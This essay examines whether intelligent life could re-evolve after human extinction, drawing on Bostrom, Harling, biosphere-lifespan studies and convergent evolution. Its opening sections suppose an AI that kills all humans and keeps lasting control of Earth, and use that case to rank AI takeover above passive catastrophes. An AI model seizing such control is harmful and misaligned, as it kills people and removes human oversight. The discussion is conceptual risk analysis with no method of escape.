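# Could intelligent life evolve again after human extinction, and would an AI takeover prevent it?

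## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Many animals could survive whatever killed the last people, and over millions of years one of their lineages might evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation. This possibility is called re-evolution. The term refers to a successor species with its own successor civilisation, not to the return of Homo sapiens. The idea draws on evolutionary biology and moral philosophy. In recent years it has mattered mostly to people who try to rank the threats to humanity. Some of them conclude from it that a lasting takeover of Earth by artificial intelligence (AI) would be worse than a pandemic or a nuclear war that killed as many people.

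Suppose an engineered pathogen kills every human but cannot infect any other animal. Forests grow over the cities, and chimpanzees, elephants and crows live much as before, or better. Now suppose instead that an AI system kills everyone and then goes on running Earth. It keeps the mines and power stations working, builds whatever its goals require, and decides what happens on every stretch of land. The same number of people die in both cases, but the pathogen has no goals and does nothing more once its hosts are gone, while the AI may still be in charge a million years later.

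A pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact is a passive catastrophe because it does its damage but does not act to prevent recovery. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of Earth's resources against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. The simplest comparison between the two covers only takeovers that kill everyone.

Re-evolution matters only if the pathogen kills everyone. A disease that killed 99 per cent of people would leave roughly 80 million survivors, more than lived in the Roman Empire. With knowledge of modern farming and the supplies left by a rich civilisation, they would probably rebuild, and the future would still be human.

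### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the ranking runs as follows.

1. After human extinction, Earth would stay habitable for large, complex animals for a long time.
2. Within that time, another species might evolve the intelligence needed for a technological civilisation.
3. The future of that successor civilisation would have some worth.
4. An AI in lasting control of Earth would prevent such a civilisation from arising.
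5. So an AI takeover that kills everyone destroys more than a passive catastrophe that kills everyone: it destroys the human future and also the chance of a successor's.

The step about AI control separates the AI case from the pathogen case. It concerns foreclosure, which means that whoever controls Earth removes the possibility of a successor civilisation. The earlier steps concern what a passive catastrophe would leave behind, and whether they are true doesn't depend on AI. If the odds of re-evolution are one in a million, or if a successor's future would be worth next to nothing, the pathogen and the AI do almost equal harm, however thoroughly the AI forecloses. If the odds are good and a successor's future would be worth about as much as a human one, the AI does far more harm by foreclosing it.

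The argument widens that gap by showing that human extinction from a pandemic might be a smaller loss than people had thought, because intelligent life may evolve again afterwards. It does not show that AI takeover would be any worse than they had thought, compared with a future in which humans survive and flourish. Someone who regards the loss of the human future as total in both cases therefore has to lower their estimate of the loss from a pandemic, which moves AI takeover up the ranking.

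The argument also assumes, though the numbered steps leave this out, that the AI's own use of Earth would be worth less than what a successor civilisation would have made of it. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation could be valuable may accept every step about biology and still reject or reverse the ranking. The argument also compares only outcomes, but where to put effort depends as well on how likely each catastrophe is and how much anyone can do to prevent it.

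### When people expected humans to return

The belief that intelligence would return after a catastrophe is much older than the theory of evolution. Thomas Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) traces it to ancient philosophers who held that nature eventually realises every possibility, so whatever perishes will return. Arthur Lovejoy named this idea the principle of plenitude in 1936.

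In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, Moynihan explained how the principle ruled out permanent extinction. Thinkers who had no notion of a merely logical possibility took "possible" to mean "sometimes happens". On this view, humans exist now, so they are among the things that sometimes happen, and such things will happen again. Humans will therefore exist again, however long the gap. This argument doesn't depend on humans being valuable, and Moynihan finds it in pagan writers who were fairly indifferent to humanity's place in the world. Christian writers added that creation is as full of valuable things as it can be, and that a permanent absence of minds would spoil it.

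People kept this belief even after discovering that disasters had destroyed past forms of life. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley, two English natural philosophers, proposed such disasters between the 1660s and the 1710s, and Moynihan recounts in an essay on early geology that both supposed people had reappeared after each one. The French philosopher Denis Diderot expressed the same belief at a dinner party in the 1760s, when someone asked him whether humans would go extinct. He said yes, but added that the "biped animal who carries the name man" would be back after several million years. Moynihan retells the story in The Conversation's *The end of the world*, and also quotes a British astronomer who in 1750 compared the destruction of Earth to the "Birth-Days or Mortalities" of ordinary life. If replacements are certain to arrive, there is no great reason to fear extinction beyond the deaths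 it involves and the long wait that follows.

Confidence that humanlike beings would return after extinction faded slowly. Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s that if Earth perished, the human species would disappear with it for good. The geologist Charles Lyell suggested in his *Principles of Geology* that the iguanodon might one day return to the woods, but by the late 1850s he conceded in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be the same for humans as for other animals. He still expected "more intellectual beings" to follow after humanity was gone, which is close to the present idea of a successor species. On Moynihan's timeline, belief that something humanlike would inevitably re-evolve was still common in 1918, and biologists began to insist in the 1960s that evolution on other planets need not produce humanoids. In an article from the same year, *Existential risk and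 human extinction* (2020), he credits three sciences with the change: geology, which revealed Earth's violent past; the study of populations, which treated humanity as one vulnerable species; and probability theory, which let people estimate distant dangers.

It is harder to settle how universal the old belief was. According to a 2023 essay in Salon, also by a student of this history, nearly everyone in the Western world agreed about two centuries ago that human extinction was impossible. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that scholars who have looked into the matter do not dispute that plenitude was dominant up to the late Middle Ages, and argue mainly over how different thinkers used it. But he also compares the written record to the fossil record, in which most of what once existed has left no trace, and even some famous thinkers were exceptions. David Hume wrote in 1754 that man would share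 in extinction equally with every animal and vegetable. It is therefore hard to support the claim that people before the Enlightenment could not even conceive of permanent extinction. But their writings give good support to the more modest claim that many educated people expected humans to return and worried less about extinction because of it.

The present argument shares the old reasoning's claim that a replacement would reduce the loss, but it does not assume that a replacement is certain to appear or that it would be human.

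### Bostrom on a new intelligent species

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently destroy its prospects of developing in a desirable way. He had introduced the term in 2002. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, if it happens. "Premature" means before technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. The category is broader than human extinction, and includes a collapse that a society survives but can never recover from.

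An example Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why he ranks extinction so high. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger, because killing everyone removes all the rest of history, perhaps a billion years of it. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, the planet has room for at least ten million billion more human lives. He regarded that figure as conservative because it leaves out settlement in space.

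In Parfit's comparison, the death of the last 1 per cent matters so much because nobody comes afterwards. If another species later built a civilisation on Earth, part of what Parfit counted as lost would exist after all. A late start would not necessarily reduce that value much. Bostrom, discussing how long humanity might take to reach and use the resources of space, calls a delay of several million years "brief" on the relevant scale. The same should hold for a successor that reached space, though a wait of several hundred million years would matter more because Earth's lifespan is limited.

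Bostrom briefly addressed the possibility that a new intelligent species would evolve in the billion or so years before the sun overheats Earth, calling it conceivable but "very far from certain". He thought it would be less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and humanity's other close relatives, as he expected in many extinction scenarios. He added that a new species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value, since he thought intelligence was necessary for a good future but did not guarantee one.

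Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" covers any creature able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines it this broadly because membership of a biological species does not seem to be what matters. If people's descendants changed so much, through evolution or their own technology, that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, that need not be a disaster, and Bostrom thought that permanently blocking all such change might be one. But a civilisation founded by the descendants of chimpanzees would also be intelligent and originate on Earth. Taken literally, the definition might suggest that human extinction followed by such a civilisation would only interrupt "humanity" and would not be an existential catastrophe.

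Bostrom closed this gap by stipulating that every premature extinction of humanity is an existential catastrophe, whatever may evolve later. He grants that some of these extinctions might be "relatively benign" according to some theories of value. This is consistent because his definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad. One would very probably be bad, but it could in principle be beneficial, for instance by preventing a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. The forum post *Existential risks are not just about humanity* reaches a similar result from the definition used by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, which concerns the potential of humanity or its descendants. It argues that how bad an existential catastrophe is depends partly on whether unrelated moral agents will exist later. Under both definitions, the pathogen and the AI can each cause an existential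 catastrophe, but the term doesn't settle which does more harm.

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. One was "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity but achieves very little of value with it. He included in this class an AI scenario in which unconscious machines replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable world with perhaps nobody there to benefit. He judged such failures to be of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, since each could waste nearly the whole future. According to the re-evolution argument, the AI scenario could cause a loss on that scale, but not every extinction would, because intelligent life might evolve again.

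### Human threats and total threats

The explicit comparison between routes to extinction appears in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* (Harling, 2020). "X-risk" is short for existential risk. Robert Harling posted it on 3 June 2020, after a conversation with Ord, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that he had not come across the argument before, but was not sure it was new.

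Harling complained that people care about existential risks because an event might rule out a great future for intelligent life, but then estimate the chance that it kills all humans or prevents human civilisation from recovering. The two probabilities differ if another species could take humanity's place, and the size of the difference depends on the disaster. Harling compared a genetically engineered pathogen that infects only humans with an asteroid 15 kilometres across, which kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. (His versions kill 99 per cent of humans, which is probably too few, for the reason given earlier.) The pathogen leaves the other apes alive, but the asteroid kills them along with nearly every other large land animal, so whatever evolves next has to begin from smaller creatures.

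Harling proposed two terms to mark the difference. A "human existential threat" would prevent humanity from attaining a great future. A "total existential threat" would prevent any intelligent life that originates on Earth from attaining one. Both fall under Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe," which includes every premature human extinction. Harling added that even "total" might be too strong, since intelligence could arise on other planets. He said an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might threaten life there too, while climate change on Earth could not.

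Harling discussed AI only briefly, in a note to a set of illustrative risk estimates. It seemed to him that if an unaligned AI caused human extinction, it would also cause the extinction of any equally intelligent beings that evolved naturally. On this view, AI is a total threat for a different reason from the asteroid. An asteroid lowers the odds of a successor by killing the animals from which one might descend. An AI could spare every ape and elephant and still prevent a successor, because it would be there when their descendants began to make tools. Harling did not say why it would stop them, and he hedged the claim with "seems".

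He cautiously suggested that threats damaging much of the living world, such as nuclear war and global warming, might deserve more weight relative to engineered diseases, and that some money might move from work on those diseases to AI research. He doubted that this would change which risks people worry about most. He assumed without argument that a successor's future could matter as much as a human one, and he offered his figures as speculation. He also did not know how much a longer wait for a successor should count against it. In his illustration, one might appear a million years after the pathogen but a hundred million years after the asteroid.

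## How long would evolution have, and what would it start from?

Harling imagined that a successor might take a hundred million years to appear after a large asteroid impact. That is possible only if Earth's habitable window, the time left in which it can support large, complex animals, is at least that long. The window's length depends mainly on the sun, which brightens by a little under 1 per cent every hundred million years as its core contracts and fuses hydrogen faster. Large animals will have died out long before the sun swells into a red giant, in about 5 billion years, and probably swallows Earth.

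### How the window closes

A slow chemical cycle counteracts the warming caused by extra sunlight. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide (CO2). Rain dissolves some of it and reacts with silicate rock, a process called weathering, and rivers carry the products to the sea. There they form shells and limestone, which store the carbon until heat deep inside Earth releases it through volcanoes again. Weathering speeds up in warm conditions, so a hotter Earth loses CO2, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. The cycle regulates the climate over roughly half a million years.

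As the sun brightens, this cycle can stop sustaining life in two ways. If weathering responds strongly to temperature, it keeps the planet cool but removes so much CO2 that plants can no longer photosynthesise. If it responds weakly, plants have enough CO2 but eventually die of heat. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different estimates of how strongly weathering responds and how little CO2 a plant can live on.

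Plants differ in how much CO2 they need. Most species, including wheat, rice and nearly all trees, use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which stops when CO2 falls to between 30 and 150 parts per million (ppm), depending on the species, the temperature and the estimate. The air now holds more than 400 ppm. Maize, sugar cane and many tropical grasses use a form called C4, which concentrates CO2 inside the leaf and works at 10 ppm or less.

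In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that the biosphere would last only another 100 million years, because they assumed it would end with the loss of C3 plants. Caldeira and Kasting modelled the greenhouse effect more accurately in *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992) and assumed that C4 plants would survive longer. They found that plants would last another 900 million years if too little CO2 killed them, or 1.5 billion if heat did, taking a global average of 50°C as the limit for survival. Many later researchers reused their climate equations, and most of them estimated that land plants would die out between 500 million and 1.3 billion years from now.

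Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued that these estimates were too short. Evidence from past climates suggests that weathering responds to temperature less than half as strongly as Caldeira and Kasting assumed. Plants also speed up weathering, because their roots release CO2 into the soil, which helps dissolve rock. In the new model, weathering slows as plants weaken, so the fall in atmospheric CO2 slows and temporarily reverses. Land plants in the model survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat stops photosynthesis.

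Part of this gain comes from more generous limits on what plants can endure. When Graham and colleagues put Caldeira and Kasting's weathering values into their own model, plants still lasted 1.3 billion years, because the model lets C4 plants live at 2.9 ppm of CO2. With the older limit of 10 ppm, the figure falls to about 900 million. Graham and colleagues also set the heat limit at 65°C, based on a grass near hot springs that tolerates that temperature around its roots for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a fungus that carries a particular virus. Using the usual limit of 50°C shortens the result by a few hundred million years.

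Two later studies mostly support the longer estimate. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added the weathering of rock on the ocean floor, which can shorten the future of plants by about 300 million years if it responds strongly to temperature. They still thought a lifespan of more than a billion years likely. Fluctuations in volcanic CO2 were a bigger worry. In simulations with strong seafloor weathering and mild fluctuations, fewer than 1 per cent of futures lost their land plants within 800 million years. With fluctuations ten times as large, 84 per cent did. The larger fluctuations often cut volcanic output almost to zero, which is hard to believe, but land plants also died out early in a sizeable share of runs with intermediate fluctuations, which matched the geological record more closely.

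Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model, which represents clouds, ice and regional differences that simpler models leave out. Their model warmed less than the simpler ones as sunlight increased. They calculated that plants could last another 1.35 to 1.84 billion years if weathering is strong and 1.68 to 1.87 billion if it is weak. They computed 29 separate steady climates without simulating the carbon cycle itself, and they describe the results as limiting cases. Another three-dimensional model they cite has the oceans starting to boil away in a runaway greenhouse after only 1.1 billion years.

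### Why animals have less time than plants

These dates are all for the last surviving vegetation. At the far end of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's range, it might consist of cactus-like plants and water weeds living on 1 ppm of CO2. Large animals need plenty of food, breathable air and tolerable temperatures, and they could lose any of these before the last plants die.

C3 plants now account for 70 to 82 per cent of what land plants produce. In the two main simulations by Graham and colleagues, they die out after 500 million and 800 million years. Animals could survive this, since C4 grasslands already feed large herds, and in the longer simulation C4 productivity stays above its present level until 1.1 billion years from now. But the forests would disappear, along with the fruit that apes eat.

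Oxygen is a firmer limit. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated the chemistry of the air, oceans and crust from 600 million years ago to the present about 400,000 times, with randomly chosen values for the uncertain quantities. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's conditions and continued those into the future. Oxygen stayed above 10 per cent of its present level for 1.05 billion years on average, plus or minus 160 million, and above 1 per cent for only about 30 million years more. It collapsed as the planet warmed and plants and plankton ran short of CO2. The long-term decline disappeared when they repeated the simulations with a sun of constant brightness.

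Even 10 per cent of today's oxygen level is far too little for large animals. Air at the summit of Everest holds about a third as much oxygen as air at sea level, and people cannot live there for long. Large animals would therefore suffocate somewhat before Ozaki and Reinhard's date. That date may be too early, though, because they assumed that weathering responds to temperature more strongly than Graham and colleagues think it does. The newer plant models don't show when oxygen would fall, because Graham and colleagues hold it at 21 per cent of the air throughout. Plants could grow for the extra hundreds of millions of years in those models, but large animals might not be able to breathe.

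Heat may threaten mammals even sooner. *From climate models to planetary habitability* (2016) adopts a range of 0 to 50°C for complex cold-blooded animals and notes that the limits for warm-blooded ones are harder to define. Mammals overheat when the air is too hot and humid for them to shed body heat. *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) applies this limit to a forecast of where the continents will be in about 250 million years, when they are expected to merge near the equator. Most land would then be far from the sea, the sun would be about 2.5 per cent brighter, and volcanic activity could raise CO2 to between 410 and 816 ppm. According to a University of Bristol press release, *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals* (2023), only 8 to 16 per cent of the land would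 suit mammals.

On today's land area, that would be 12 to 24 million square kilometres; South America covers about 18 million. Some mammals might survive in an area that size until the supercontinent broke up. They might also evolve more tolerance of heat, although according to the press release their upper limit has changed little so far, while their tolerance of cold has improved. The forecast also depends on the continents meeting in the tropics. It makes a severe crisis among mammals plausible in 250 million years, but it doesn't show that all large animals would die out.

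These separate limits explain why popular figures differ so much. Ord told Big Think, an online magazine, that complex life probably has about 500 million years before Earth gets too hot. That matches the earlier of Graham and colleagues' two dates for the loss of C3 plants. Harling assumed 600 million years, and Bostrom's "billion or so" is close to both Caldeira and Kasting's lower figure and the collapse of oxygen. Microbes would last much longer. O'Malley-James and Greaves (2012) estimate in *Swansong Biospheres* that single-celled life could survive in cool refuges for up to 2.8 billion years. *Causes and timing of future biosphere extinctions* models microbes, more complex cells and multicellular life separately, and also finds that multicellular life dies out first. The best estimate of the time available for re-evolution is roughly 500 million to 1 billion years, with a serious risk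 to mammals much earlier.

### Measured against the past

Even the short end of that range is a long time in the history of animals. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 5 to 8 million years ago. An asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and the first mammals appeared about 200 million years ago. Five hundred million years ago, no animal with a backbone lived on land.

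If a catastrophe left only small mammals, 500 million years would be more than seven times as long as evolution has had since the dinosaurs died out, and more than twice as long as the whole history of mammals. If the supercontinent ends the age of mammals in 250 million years, however, evolution would have time to repeat that history only once, with little to spare. Time is therefore a minor constraint if evolution starts from apes, but it could be a serious one if evolution has to start from something like a shrew. These intervals may also be poor guides to how long intelligent life would take to evolve again, since people can look back only on a history that led to people.

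### What each catastrophe would leave alive

A disease that killed only humans would leave the most favourable starting point. Replying to Harling's post, a commenter named Carl argued that chimpanzees would be well placed to evolve as humans did, because they shared an ancestor with humans only millions of years ago. He thought intelligent life was relatively likely to re-emerge in that case, and added that more distant relatives might evolve intelligence if the primates died too.

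Chimpanzees have hands that can grip and make simple tools, large brains for their size, and young that learn skills from older animals. The human lineage began with a similar body and was building cities within 8 million years. The chimpanzee lineage has had the same amount of time since the two split and has built nothing comparable. The human case shows that such a change can happen quickly, but it is little evidence of how often it would happen.

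The argument also depends on the disease sparing chimpanzees, but their close relation to humans makes them more likely to catch it. A virus that causes colds in people killed several wild chimpanzees in Uganda in 2013, and gorillas at a San Diego zoo caught COVID-19 in 2021. Ebola has killed large numbers of wild gorillas. A pathogen infectious and lethal enough to kill everyone might well infect the other apes, unless someone had designed it to depend on a feature that only humans have. Isolation could still protect some forest populations, because the disease would have to reach them before its human carriers died out.

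In a nuclear war, the main danger far from the targets would be nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. In models of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, average global temperatures drop by several degrees and many regions get much less rain. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas live in equatorial Africa, far from the likely targets, but they depend on forests that rarely or never freeze and that fruit through much of the year. Rats, crows and other small animals with varied diets would stand a better chance, as would many animals in the sea.

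Small mammals, birds, lizards, turtles and some crocodiles survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If a similar impact now killed all the great apes, as Harling supposed, the nearest surviving relatives of humans might be small monkeys or lemurs, or no primates might survive. Human ancestors were small mammals when the earlier asteroid struck, so evolution has already produced a technological species from that starting point once, in 66 million years.

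Another point in Carl's reply weakens the comparison between disasters. Humans have stores of food, and could draw energy from the oceans and dead plants or make food without sunlight, so an asteroid like the last one would be unlikely to kill everybody. One that did would have to be much worse, and would also kill far more of the other species. The same reasoning applies to a nuclear winter. Humans live in more places and eat more things than any other ape, so a disaster that kills people by cold and hunger is likely to kill the other apes before the last people. Among passive catastrophes, only one that targets human biology could easily leave our closest relatives in good condition.

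Our closest living relatives, the other great apes, may not outlive us. Conservationists class every one of their species as endangered or critically endangered, because people clear their forests, hunt them and pass on diseases. Perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, and the rarest orangutan species has fewer than a thousand animals. If humans died out tomorrow, the clearing and hunting would stop and some wild populations would probably recover, though most apes in zoos and laboratories would starve. But there might be no wild apes left if humans survived for another two centuries before dying out.

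If the apes died out too, intelligent life would take longer to evolve again, but it still could. Macaques and baboons are numerous, eat almost anything and do well around people. Their lineage split from that of the apes some 25 to 30 million years ago, which is a small fraction of the time evolution would have. Elephants and some birds are also candidates, though their lineages split from ours much earlier. Human extinction in the near future would leave fewer large mammals than it would have 50,000 years ago, because humans have since killed off many of them.

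### Could a successor build an industry?

A species with human intelligence would still need materials and energy, and humans have already dug up the ores and fuels that were easiest to reach. How much this would hinder a later species depends on how long that species takes to appear.

Metals are the lesser problem, because mining scatters them without destroying them. Iron makes up about 5 per cent of Earth's crust, and the steel in abandoned cities would rust into iron oxides, which are themselves ore. The great banded iron deposits formed when the early oceans held little oxygen and will not form again while the air is breathable, but people have used only part of them. Copper is scarcer. Many of its largest deposits form above places where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, and most of those people mine are less than about 70 million years old. Over tens of millions of years new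 ones would form, and uplift and erosion would bring them within reach. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, forms near the surface wherever heavy tropical rain weathers rock for long enough, often a few million years.

Fuel is different because burning destroys it. Britain began to industrialize using shallow coal, much of which is now gone. But the world still has more than a century's supply of known, minable coal at current rates of use, including thick seams near the surface in Wyoming and Australia. Humans might burn these too before dying out. New coal begins as peat, which is building up today in Indonesia, Siberia and the Congo basin. Peat can become usable fuel within about 15 million years, the age of the brown coal that Germany burns in the Rhineland. Some of California's oil comes from rock of a similar age. The Wyoming seams are older, but they too formed after the dinosaurs died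 out.

A successor descended from chimpanzees might therefore have less accessible fuel than one descended from shrews. Eight million years is too short for much new coal to form, so the chimpanzees' descendants would have to use the coal that humans had left and any that erosion had since uncovered. Erosion lowers the continents by tens of metres per million years on average, enough to expose some seams that are now deep underground. After 50 million years or more, the stock of shallow fuel could be largely renewed.

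A new civilization may not need fossil fuels to industrialize. Ironmakers used charcoal for thousands of years before they used coal, and Brazil still smelts iron with it on a large scale. Running water can drive machinery and later generate electricity. Whether a society could develop modern industry without coal is uncertain, because charcoal takes a great deal of land and humans never had to try. Industrialization would probably be slower, but even a ten-thousand-year delay would be very short compared with the time Earth will remain habitable.

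A successor species that evolved very late would face permanent shortages. The amount of uranium-235, which most nuclear reactors depend on, halves every 700 million years, and nothing on Earth replaces it. Once the C3 plants had gone, there would be almost no trees and so hardly any timber or charcoal. Wood also stops burning steadily when oxygen falls below about 16 per cent of the air, roughly three-quarters of the present level, so fires would fail at oxygen levels that many animals could still breathe.

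## Does evolution tend to produce human-level intelligence?

A successor species that arrived early enough would probably have the time and raw materials to build a technological civilisation. It would also have to evolve the intelligence to do so, and humans are the only known example. Biologists disagree about how much one example proves. Some point to convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, and expect something like human intelligence to arise again. Others think human intelligence was a peculiarity of one branch of the apes, no more likely to evolve again than the elephant's trunk.

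### The case for repetition

The best-known advocate of convergence is the Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris. One of his standard examples is the camera eye, which uses a lens to project an image onto a retina. Humans and octopuses both have one, but Conway Morris (2022) notes in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* that their last common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. Sabre teeth evolved in both cats and thylacosmilids, extinct South American relatives of the marsupials, and C4 photosynthesis has evolved scores of times. He concludes that there are few workable designs and that evolution keeps arriving at them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, he considers intelligence and tool-making inevitable once life exists.

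He also argues that new organs mostly reuse old parts. The proteins in the lens of the eye first had other functions in microbes, and single-celled organisms already had many components of a nervous system, so the loss of one lineage seldom removes the materials for an organ. He denies that mass extinctions change evolution's direction. Mammals were already diversifying before the asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and he thinks a cooling planet would have favoured them over the dinosaurs anyway, so the impact only brought the change forward by about 50 million years. This can't be tested, and some dinosaurs lived inside the polar circles, so cold might not have wiped them out.

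### What clever animals can do

Intelligence also seems to have evolved more than once, because the cleverest animals are scattered across the tree of life. Crows and several kinds of mammal use tools, and wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another animal's gaze (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*). The octopus also uses tools, though its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm.

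In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University tested whether ravens can plan. They taught five captive birds to open a puzzle box with a particular stone tool. Then they took the box away, let each bird choose from a tray holding the tool and some useless objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens opened it with the tool in 86 per cent of cases. Ravens don't use tools in the wild, so they weren't relying on a specialised instinct. Critics replied that the birds might simply have learned to prefer whatever object had earned them food before.

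To test whether birds understand cause and effect, researchers have also floated food out of reach in a tube partly filled with water, where a bird can raise it by dropping in stones. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that their six New Caledonian crows generally preferred objects that sink to objects that float, and tubes of water to tubes of sand. But when the baited tube was too narrow for stones, the crows did not work out which of the two wider tubes beside it was joined to it by a hidden pipe. Conway Morris takes such failures as a sign that crows never grasp that things happen for a reason, whereas a child quickly finds the answer. However, when Lucy Cheke and colleagues gave children similar tasks in 2012, only those aged eight or more solved all of them at the first attempt, and children of five to seven did about as well as the birds.

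Elephants can learn when they need help. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues reported on twelve elephants in Thailand that had to work in pairs, each pulling one end of a rope to drag in a table of food. If one pulled alone, the rope slipped out. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner, and one young female learned to stand on her end while her partner pulled. Some octopuses carry halved coconut shells to hide under later. Some dolphins off Western Australia wear sponges on their snouts while they search the sea bed, a habit that daughters learn from their mothers.

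It is less clear that these animals are converging on human intelligence in particular. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that psychologists search animals for abilities they know from humans, such as planning and causal reasoning, and so rank other species as lesser versions of ourselves. They think experiments rarely rule out simpler explanations, and they cite a continuing dispute over how New Caledonian crows choose tools. In their view, thinking is inseparable from how the body senses and moves, so animals with beaks, trunks or suckers should evolve different kinds of mind. If they are right, a clever animal isn't partway to evolving the ability to do engineering.

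Anatomy gives firmer evidence that intelligence evolved more than once. The ancestors of birds and mammals parted about 324 million years ago, and their forebrains have since diverged. Mammals rely on the cortex, a layered sheet, for much of their complex thought, while birds rely mostly on dense clusters of cells. According to a 2025 review, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots with brains of 1 to 25 grams match the abilities of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Both groups separately evolved a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, with a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine. Another 2025 study, by Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues, found that similar sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, which suggests that they evolved separately.

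Researchers still dispute how much of their forebrain structure birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long debate over which forebrain regions correspond across vertebrates. But the last common ancestor of birds and mammals had a small brain, so evolution has produced brains good at solving hard problems at least twice among vertebrates, and probably once more in octopuses.

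### The bird that lost flight twice

The most literal case of evolution repeating itself comes from Aldabra, a coral atoll in the Indian Ocean. White-throated rails, which are chicken-sized birds, flew there from Madagascar, found no ground predators and lost the ability to fly. Then the sea covered the atoll and killed every land animal on it. Limestone deposited during the flood is about 118,000 to 136,000 years old.

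In *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, Hume and Martill found that two wing bones from before the flood were almost identical to those of the flightless rail that lives on Aldabra now. A leg bone from after the flood, roughly 100,000 years old, has the sturdy build of a bird that was losing flight or had lost it. A flightless rail could neither have survived the flood nor crossed the ocean, so flying rails must have colonised the atoll again and lost flight again. Biologists call this iterative evolution. According to the University of Kent's *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail* (2020), this was among the fastest losses of flight on record in birds, and rails have lost flight independently on many islands.

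Big Think uses the rail to introduce the question of whether something like humans could re-evolve, and calls the return of intelligence an "overwhelmingly safe bet". The rail's re-evolution is weak evidence for that claim. Flying rails had survived on Madagascar, so evolution started again from the same species with nearly the same genes. Human extinction would leave no species that close to us. The apes that gave rise to humans died out millions of years ago, and chimpanzees have been evolving separately ever since. The rails also lost the ability to fly, and losing an ability is usually easier than gaining one. A bird can become flightless by growing smaller wings and flight muscles, which saves energy from the start. Human intelligence took a long series of additions to the brain, the hands, the voice and the length of childhood. Ord was more cautious in the same article and called re-evolution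 "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

### Gould's tape and Lineweaver's elephants

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould defended the opposite view with a thought experiment. He argued that if the tape of life were rewound by some 600 million years and run again, the outcome would be totally different. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* explains that Gould saw no obvious superiority in the few body plans that survived from the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If conditions then had been slightly different, a small swimming animal called *Pikaia* might have died out, and there would have been no vertebrates.

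Gould imagined replaying evolution from a much earlier point than a successor species would start from. Human extinction would leave vertebrates and mammals alive, and probably primates too, so most of the lucky events he described would not have to happen again. His argument counts against intelligence arising again only if the last step, from a clever mammal to a technological one, also depended on luck.

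Evolution can be rerun with bacteria. Richard Lenski's laboratory in Michigan has kept 12 populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestor, in identical conditions since 1988, and periodically freezes samples. These bacteria normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, although the flasks contain plenty of it. After more than 30,000 generations, one population began to do so. Zachary Blount and colleagues then thawed older samples from that population and let them evolve again. Only samples from generation 20,000 or later repeated the change, so an earlier mutation had probably made it more likely.

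Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, accepted the result but thought it had "only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. The ability is therefore common among bacteria, even though one population needed luck to evolve it. The same argument doesn't work for human-level intelligence, because no other species has it.

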